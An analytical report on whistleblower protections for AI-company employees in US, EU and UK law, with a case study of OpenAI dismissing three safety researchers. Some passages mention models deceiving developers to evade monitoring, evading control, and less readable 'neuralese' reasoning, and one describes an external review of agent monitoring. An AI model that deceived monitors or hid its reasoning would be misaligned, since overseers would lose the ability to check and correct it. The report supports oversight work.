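LawAI supports a new law but accepts that a badly designed one could do harm. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could learn a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

S. 1792 avoids most of the risk to company secrets because it does not protect disclosures to rivals or the public. Some risk remains because it protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. The Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company would have little recourse if a senator read its secret design aloud on the Senate floor. LawAI suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated office that can handle secrets securely.

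That would suit a report about weak security or a dangerous test result, but not one about the government itself. A better compromise might be to create the office and keep Congress on the list, perhaps with a secure way to send technical material to committees.

Informed people disagree about danger, so an employer could also face a claim over a decision that most experts would defend. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades. This is a good answer to the objection that the wording is new, but most of the experience with that standard comes from government workplaces.

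Employers also worry that a poor performer will report a danger in order to become hard to fire. The bill gives them a defence if they can prove by clear and convincing evidence that they would have dismissed the person anyway. That standard is demanding, and a company that kept bad personnel records might lose a case it deserved to win. Congress has accepted this drawback for airlines, where hundreds of people can die if a danger goes unreported. The argument for accepting it for AI companies looks at least as strong, if the risks are anything like what their own leaders describe.

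### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill has both Republican and Democratic supporters, which is unusual for AI legislation, but it has not passed.

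In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment adds contractors, but the 2025 text already covers them.

The House and Senate have to agree on a final text of the defence bill, and negotiators can drop provisions that either side proposed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still seeking additions to the bill at the start of December, with much of the attention on exports of AI chips to China. At that point, it was not publicly settled whether the whistleblower amendment would be in the final text.

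Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. The procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any single lawmaker can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, without saying who or what had stopped the attempt.

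Broader talks about AI safety also stalled that month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had failed to agree on a bill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. If the protections have not become law by that date, through the defence bill or another one, sponsors will have to reintroduce them under a new bill number. They could reuse the same text, but committees would have to start again.

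Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they will choose which bills the committees consider. They would still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end a Senate debate, and the bill's Republican sponsors might help find them. President Trump could also veto the bill.

In a letter, the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would also have required safety plans and incident reports from AI companies, so the letter is weak evidence of how Trump would respond to a law that only banned retaliation.

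### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two House proposals would regulate AI companies directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one of them, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page draft in June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that penalties could reach $1 million a day.

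The draft has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues credit it, "to an extent", with the same strengths as Grassley's bill, such as a reasonable-belief standard and a ban on forced arbitration, but they consider Grassley's stronger. Obernolte has also co-sponsored the whistleblower bill, so he apparently doesn't see the two as competing.

The draft has since been split into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 bills containing most of it had passed the House Science Committee but not reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which another committee had yet to consider. Saxena lists its main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to independent review. Neither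 Saxena nor WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) mentions whistleblowers, but a short summary could easily leave out a whistleblower provision, so the bill may still contain one.

Even without one, the FRONTIER Act could help the engineer. If its duty to plan for severe risks covered biological weapons, and her company released the model without following its plan, she might be able to point to a breach of federal law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would then protect her report, as would S. 1792, under the first half of its definition of an AI violation.

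The FRONTIER Act would also give the engineer an official to tell who could intervene. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could, at least in principle, be used to stop a release within three weeks. Passing both bills would achieve more than passing either alone, because S. 1792 would protect the engineer but give no official the authority to intervene, and the FRONTIER Act might leave her unprotected.

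The FRONTIER Act could also weaken protections that some employees already have. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. California employees can now report breaches of such state duties under section 1102.5. If Congress replaced those duties with weaker federal ones, employees might have less to report, even if section 1102.5 itself did not change. In November Trahan circulated a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

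## AI-specific protections in American states, and the law in Europe

Since January 2026, California has had a whistleblower law written for AI companies. It protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Older American law mostly does not protect such warnings, for example from an engineer who finds that her company's model could help novices make a biological weapon. Her legal position would be different again in the European Union or Britain.

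### The companies and dangers SB 53 covers

The whistleblower rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Many of the bill's other duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the ban on retaliation applies regardless of revenue.

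The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
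- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate incidents, the deaths wouldn't count. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and from "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee who feared that officials would use a model to entrench themselves in power would therefore need reason to think that their plan was illegal and involved one of the three kinds of incident.

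The whistleblower rules cover more models than the company's own reporting duties do. They apply to danger from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one trained with less than 10²⁶ calculations. For example, an employee could warn about a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, even though the company wouldn't have to publish a risk assessment for it.

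### Which employees it protects

California's statute requires employers to notify only "covered employees" of their rights, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers to notify "all employees". Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

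People who test models for dangerous abilities are almost certainly covered. A training engineer could argue that managing these risks is part of the job, while a salesperson probably couldn't.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the older law on reports of lawbreaking, still protects everyone else, and SB 53 expressly leaves it intact. Kodama and Chen explain that, because of SB 53, any employee in California can now report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's published safety policy, as a violation of law. The table calls covered employees "risk staff".

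| Protection in California | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Reporting that the company broke SB 53 or another law | All employees |
| Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Risk staff |
| SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports | Risk staff |
| Notice of rights under SB 53 | Risk staff |
| An anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | Risk staff at developers with revenue above $500 million |

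The engineer tests models, so SB 53 should protect her warning. A colleague in sales who saw the same results would be protected for repeating her warning only if he could connect it to a violation. He might be able to if the company had announced that its safeguards were effective and he had good reason to think they weren't.

This limit could matter a good deal. Suppose 20 people know of a danger that breaks no law, and five of them are risk staff. Each of the 20 has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and legal protection would double that chance. The chance that at least one person reports the danger is 64 per cent if nobody is protected, 73 per cent if only the five risk staff are, and 88 per cent if all 20 are.

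Risk staff can report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports and accepts reports from the public. It also omits journalists, state legislators and outside evaluators. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking to any government agency, but it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, so an engineer reporting one would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

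The drafting of SB 53 also leaves a gap for people who report dangers as part of their work. In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that such people were only doing their jobs and so deserve no protection. Section 1102.5 expressly rules out that argument. SB 53 does not, even though it protects danger reports only when they come from people whose job is to deal with risk. A court would probably refuse to read the law in a way that defeated its purpose, but the legislature could have removed the doubt.

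### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give risk staff a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

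These minimum frequencies are slow for an engineer with three weeks until release. A company could meet both deadlines and still give her its first update after the model was on sale. The company's directors might first hear of the problem two months after that.

If the company punishes her, the burden of proof works as it would under the pending federal bill. Once she shows that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The burden is much the same when employees sue under section 1102.5. Ganz and Koch would go further and copy SB 497, a separate California law that presumes retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected report.

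SB 53's quickest remedy is a temporary injunction, which a court must grant if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during any appeal. An injunction could give the engineer her job back long before a trial, whereas under the pending federal bill she might have to wait 180 days to go to court.

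Speed matters most to foreign staff, who may have to leave the United States if they lose their jobs. Ganz and Koch propose letting such whistleblowers stay temporarily. Only the federal government could grant that permission, but whistleblowers might not need it if a state judge restores their jobs.

Under SB 53, a court can make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees, but the law doesn't double back pay, mention lost equity or ban forced arbitration. Its penalty of up to $1 million covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and violations of safety frameworks, but not retaliation. A company that sacked an employee in retaliation would instead face the employee's lawsuit and California's general labour penalties.

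The Attorney General doesn't have to answer the employee, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model's release. Her report would be exempt from public-records requests, but the Attorney General could pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The possibility of federal sharing matters if her concern is about federal officials.

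### Does SB 53 ask too much of the reporter?

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. Ganz and Koch make a more basic complaint in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, arguing that the law leaves employees to report concrete dangers that the companies should report themselves.

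A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. According to Ganz and Koch, it need not describe a specific danger, update the assessment when it discovers a new one, or act before harm occurs. They slightly overstate this, because a large developer must follow its own safety framework and report certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody has been hurt. But a company with a vague framework could know about the engineer's results and have no clear duty to tell the state, which would then hear about them only if she risked her career.

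Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will shift some of this burden by telling companies in detail what to assess, but the statute may not give it that power. The office must create a way for companies to submit summaries of risk from internal use of their models, but the statute doesn't expressly allow it to specify what the summaries must contain.

They also cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. Their article doesn't give the number of respondents, and Koch's own organisation ran the survey, so the result may not represent the industry. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, which is a first step towards understanding such concerns.

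There are reasons to set the threshold high. A small office can't investigate every complaint about a chatbot, and each report may expose trade secrets to more people. Many lesser harms, such as fraud, already break a law, so section 1102.5 covers reports about them. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

These reasons support some minimum size of harm, and 50 casualties is a low threshold compared with the disasters that AI researchers fear. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger, not proof that anyone will die. The list of three kinds of incident is harder to defend. An employee reporting a model secretly loyal to its maker might have to argue that it was evading its users' control to fit the list. Dropping the list, as Ganz and Koch's guide recommends, would do more to address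 catastrophic risk than lowering the casualty figure.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions. The original bill had some, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported, but legislators removed them by amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the act's text, does not ban retaliation, although an article in the National Law Review says the act does. The governor signed S. 8828 on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

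Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report substantial and specific public dangers. The RAISE Act leaves that protection in place and, from 1 January 2027, adds to what they can report. For example, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and an employee who knew that a company had missed the deadline could report the breach.

Illinois included whistleblower protections in SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy much of California's wording, including the part that limits protection to risk staff. They add the state's emergency management agency to the list of bodies that can receive reports, but leave out California's rules on injunctions, legal fees and the burden of proof.

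California's statute already requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same features in Illinois's law as going beyond California's approach.

The limit to risk staff matters much less in Illinois, because the state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger. SB 315 adds a ban on punishing anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. The ban doesn't specify a recipient, as the clauses that protect reports of danger do, so an employee might argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper, though a court could well read it more narrowly.

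The act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower terms are in section 20, and section 30 is about something else. A court might correct the mistake, but until then an employee can't be certain that the exemption keeps a report private.

### The European Union's three routes

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 87 AI Act*, applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive takes effect through each member state's own law. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true.

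The directive protects reports of breaches, including very likely future ones, rather than reports of danger as such. For frontier models this distinction matters less than it does in America, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. If the engineer worked in Paris and reported that the company was about to release a model in Europe without adequate safeguards against biological misuse, she would be reporting a likely breach. If the company kept the model off the European market, the argument that a breach was likely would be much weaker.

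She could report through her company's internal channel, which employers with 50 or more workers must generally have, or report to an authority without telling the company first. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, although an authority can take six months in justified cases.

The directive protects public disclosure, including to the press, in narrower circumstances. A whistleblower can go public if she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she also reported internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can go public without waiting if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

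The release is three weeks away, so waiting three months for feedback would be useless to her, and she would have to rely on imminent danger. That would be a legal risk, because the release is imminent but an attack using the model might be years away or never happen. Emailing the authority first would be safer, and she could ask for an answer before the launch.

If she met the conditions, the company couldn't hold her liable for breaking an NDA, as long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection might cover publishing the test results but wouldn't cover publishing the steps for making the weapon. If the company then dismissed her, the law would presume retaliation, and the company would have to justify its decision.

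### The August 2026 start date and the AI Office's tool

Protection for reports of AI Act violations started on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to the law firm Kinstellar, the EU whistleblower directive protected people only if their report concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

Shortly before that date, the EU amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many duties on high-risk systems, such as those companies use in hiring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. These delays don't apply to the separate rules for general-purpose models, so the whistleblower protection apparently began on schedule.

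The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), before the protection existed. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. Kinstellar adds that the office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is valuable for technical reports, because an official who receives an anonymous letter cannot ask the sender how a test worked.

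According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool for outsiders.

A report to the AI Office could have more effect than one to California. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is $150 million, or 150 times California's maximum for a single violation.

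The engineer could use the tool from San Francisco, but doing so wouldn't put them under European employment law. Kodama and Chen write that the directive protects employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities either.

The engineer would have one other safeguard if her company had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. The wording isn't limited to employees or to Europe, so it might cover an outside evaluator. But the promise is one of the ways companies show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act, and it doesn't clearly give her a right she could enforce in an American court.

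### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the EU directive doesn't apply. Its staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers every industry. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken.

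That would cover the engineer if she worked in London, and her colleague in sales too. Neither would need to expect 50 casualties. They would have to disclose facts, however, because British courts don't protect a bare opinion or allegation such as "the company is reckless." A statement like "the model coached novices through most of the steps" should qualify.

The act voids any agreement so far as it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. The lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's British contracts therefore couldn't lawfully silence an employee who reported a dangerous test result in the way the act requires. It could still deter someone who only wanted to criticise the company's strategy.

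A worker can make a disclosure to the employer or a lawyer fairly easily. To disclose to a regulator, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the subjects assigned to that regulator in the UK government's list of "prescribed persons". The list doesn't appear to include a body whose main job is AI safety. The Health and Safety Executive handles dangers to the public from people's work, which might include a model release, but it isn't an obvious place to report such a danger.

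The act can also protect a worker who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator, but the conditions are stricter. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. They must usually also have raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. The engineer has already told her manager. She could argue that telling a journalist was reasonable because only three weeks were left and there was no specialist regulator. The conditions are looser if the failure is exceptionally serious.

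If the company dismissed her for a protected disclosure, the dismissal would automatically be unfair and her compensation would have no fixed upper limit. She could ask an employment tribunal to keep her pay going until the full hearing, but would have to apply within seven days of losing her job.

### The engineer in three places

The table compares her position in San Francisco, Paris and London. The comparison is inferred from the wording of the laws, and a court might disagree.

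| Question | California | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect her warning? | Yes, because her job is testing for such risks | Probably, as a report of a likely breach of the AI Act | Yes, as a report of a danger to health or safety |
| Would it protect a colleague in sales? | Only if he reported lawbreaking | Probably | Yes |
| Which officials could she tell? | The Attorney General or a federal authority | The AI Office or a national authority | A prescribed person whose subject fits |
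| Could she tell a journalist? | No | Perhaps, if the danger is imminent | Perhaps, because she has told her manager |
| Could an official keep the model off the market? | Not under SB 53 | Yes, in the EU | No AI-specific power |

A whistleblower in London has the widest choice of recipients for her report, but only Paris has a recipient with a clear power to intervene. Her protection depends more on her job title in San Francisco than in the other two cities, which is unfortunate because most frontier companies have their headquarters in California.

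### When figures on use will appear

California's Attorney General must publish a yearly report on risk staff's disclosures under SB 53, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The report will go to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and combined. New York and Illinois will publish reports on safety incidents no later than 2028 and 2029 respectively, but their laws don't require a count of whistleblowers.

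A low count of whistleblower reports in California would be hard to interpret. The count need only include reports from risk staff that the Attorney General has reviewed. It could leave out a salesperson's report of a false statement under section 1102.5, an engineer's report to a federal agency, and all reports made through internal channels. A low count could also mean that companies were fixing problems themselves, or that employees didn't trust the state to act.

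## Internal channels and outside evaluators

Most whistleblowers report to their own company first. About three-quarters of the people who have received SEC whistleblower awards had already raised the matter internally. This group is unusual because their tips led to penalties, and few if any worked at AI companies. But an AI researcher has the same reasons to report internally first, since the company can fix a problem fastest and an internal report doesn't reveal secrets to rivals.

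### What happens to an internal report

Staff at OpenAI can take a concern to a manager or to the human resources, Compliance or Legal teams. Since April 2024 they have also been able to report anonymously at any hour through the Integrity Line. OpenAI sends reports of possible breaches of law or policy to its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams.

When a safety concern doesn't involve a broken rule, Compliance staff and the experts they consult must rely more on their own judgement to decide whether it reaches senior leaders or the board. The engineer with the biological-weapon result would need them to understand why it was alarming, and the experts might include people who had approved the launch.

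Because the Security team also looks for leakers, an employee whose evidence includes a conversation with an outsider may not want that team to handle the report.

Under SB 53, only risk staff get monthly updates on their reports, so a salesperson who files one might never learn whether anyone read it.

### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, Koch's initiative began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. It asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how well the system works. At the time, five of the six companies it targeted had not published a policy, and none of the major ones published figures.

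The campaigners argue that these policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. One insider told them that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. That may be the best argument for publishing the policies, because someone who has to ask for the policy hints that they might use it.

The campaign has had modest results. Anthropic has since published its narrow policy. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent its findings to the company's leaders, who said they were already revising the policy. AIWI still considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive. Its comparison, which dates from June 2026 or earlier, lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published no policy. Each may well have an internal channel, since California requires large developers to provide one, but outsiders can't judge it.

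### METR's access at Anthropic

Employees at some companies can now also talk to outside evaluators who work on the premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

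CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures (the models' internal designs). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

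Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An employee can therefore mention a worry to an outsider during ordinary work, without first deciding to become a whistleblower.

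METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, needs the company's approval to publish. So an employee worried about biological weapons could not find both SecureBio's expertise and METR's right to publish in one evaluator.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first test of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know it exists and roughly how much of the argument depends on it.

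### The pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a more restrictive arrangement that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

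OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to The Wall Street Journal. But the two evaluators lacked the right to disclose the redactions independently, which METR later had at Anthropic.

Companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. That worry becomes more reasonable as employees talk to evaluators more freely. It caused much of what happened at OpenAI that autumn.

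### The argument over readable reasoning

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. These models do a limited amount of computation for each word they write, so they have to write out long arguments in text that humans can read. A different design could feed a model's internal numbers back into it many times before it wrote anything, which would let it reason for longer and leave fewer readable steps. Researchers call such unreadable reasoning "neuralese".

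Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep their AI models' reasoning readable. Co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs, and Balesni circulated it at OpenAI. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, so the concern had reached the board without going through the Integrity Line or Compliance. Balesni also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

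Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep the investigators away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR then hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

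Greenblatt was now both an investigator with access to OpenAI and a campaigner against a kind of design that the company might want to use. An employee who talked to him could be doing their job or breaching confidentiality, depending on the subject.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". He also said he was worried about starting an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor.

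Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. It had another reason to be nervous about security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

Security officers called Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The officers saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later (on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal), OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

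By their accounts, the company gave each of the three a different explanation. Korbak says managers told him he had breached trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he added that they gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing.

Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

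Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and had asked the company to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes her dismissal the hardest of the three to understand.

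OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement on 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They repeated that OpenAI had acted over sensitive information, not safety concerns, and added that the inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and said the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI's phrase "pattern of misconduct".

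### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that the dismissals followed a leak inquiry and that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak describes disappearing messages as "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement.

The central dispute is whether confidential information left the company. All three researchers say they never shared any, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which could mean something less serious than leaking it, such as storing a document on a personal phone that nobody else saw.

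Nobody outside has learned what the information was, who received it or who spoke to The Information. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor Balesni and Korbak can use deleted messages as evidence of what the two said.

There is some evidence of retaliation. All three had worked on subjects that divided the company, and two say OpenAI's stated objection was to their dealings with outside safety groups. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier, after it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

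But OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism from these employees. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but glad he was allowed to say so. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed the same call for a slowdown as Wang, and OpenAI has evidently not dismissed everyone who signed. OpenAI was also investigating what it believed was a real leak of valuable information. Employers also often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal.

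Balesni himself has said that part of him wished it was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". On the public evidence, retaliation is plausible but unproven.

The effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on which account is right. An employee who has seen three people lose their jobs, and can't tell which of their actions was the offence, has good reason to avoid anything like what they did. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, though this is a second-hand report from someone with a grievance.

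### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access". In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three researchers urged the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for retreating from that promise. They also asked it to keep its models monitorable and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

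On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors' terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms Apollo published appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

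| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it, except about model architectures and other excluded information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
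| Publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and nothing about models used only internally |

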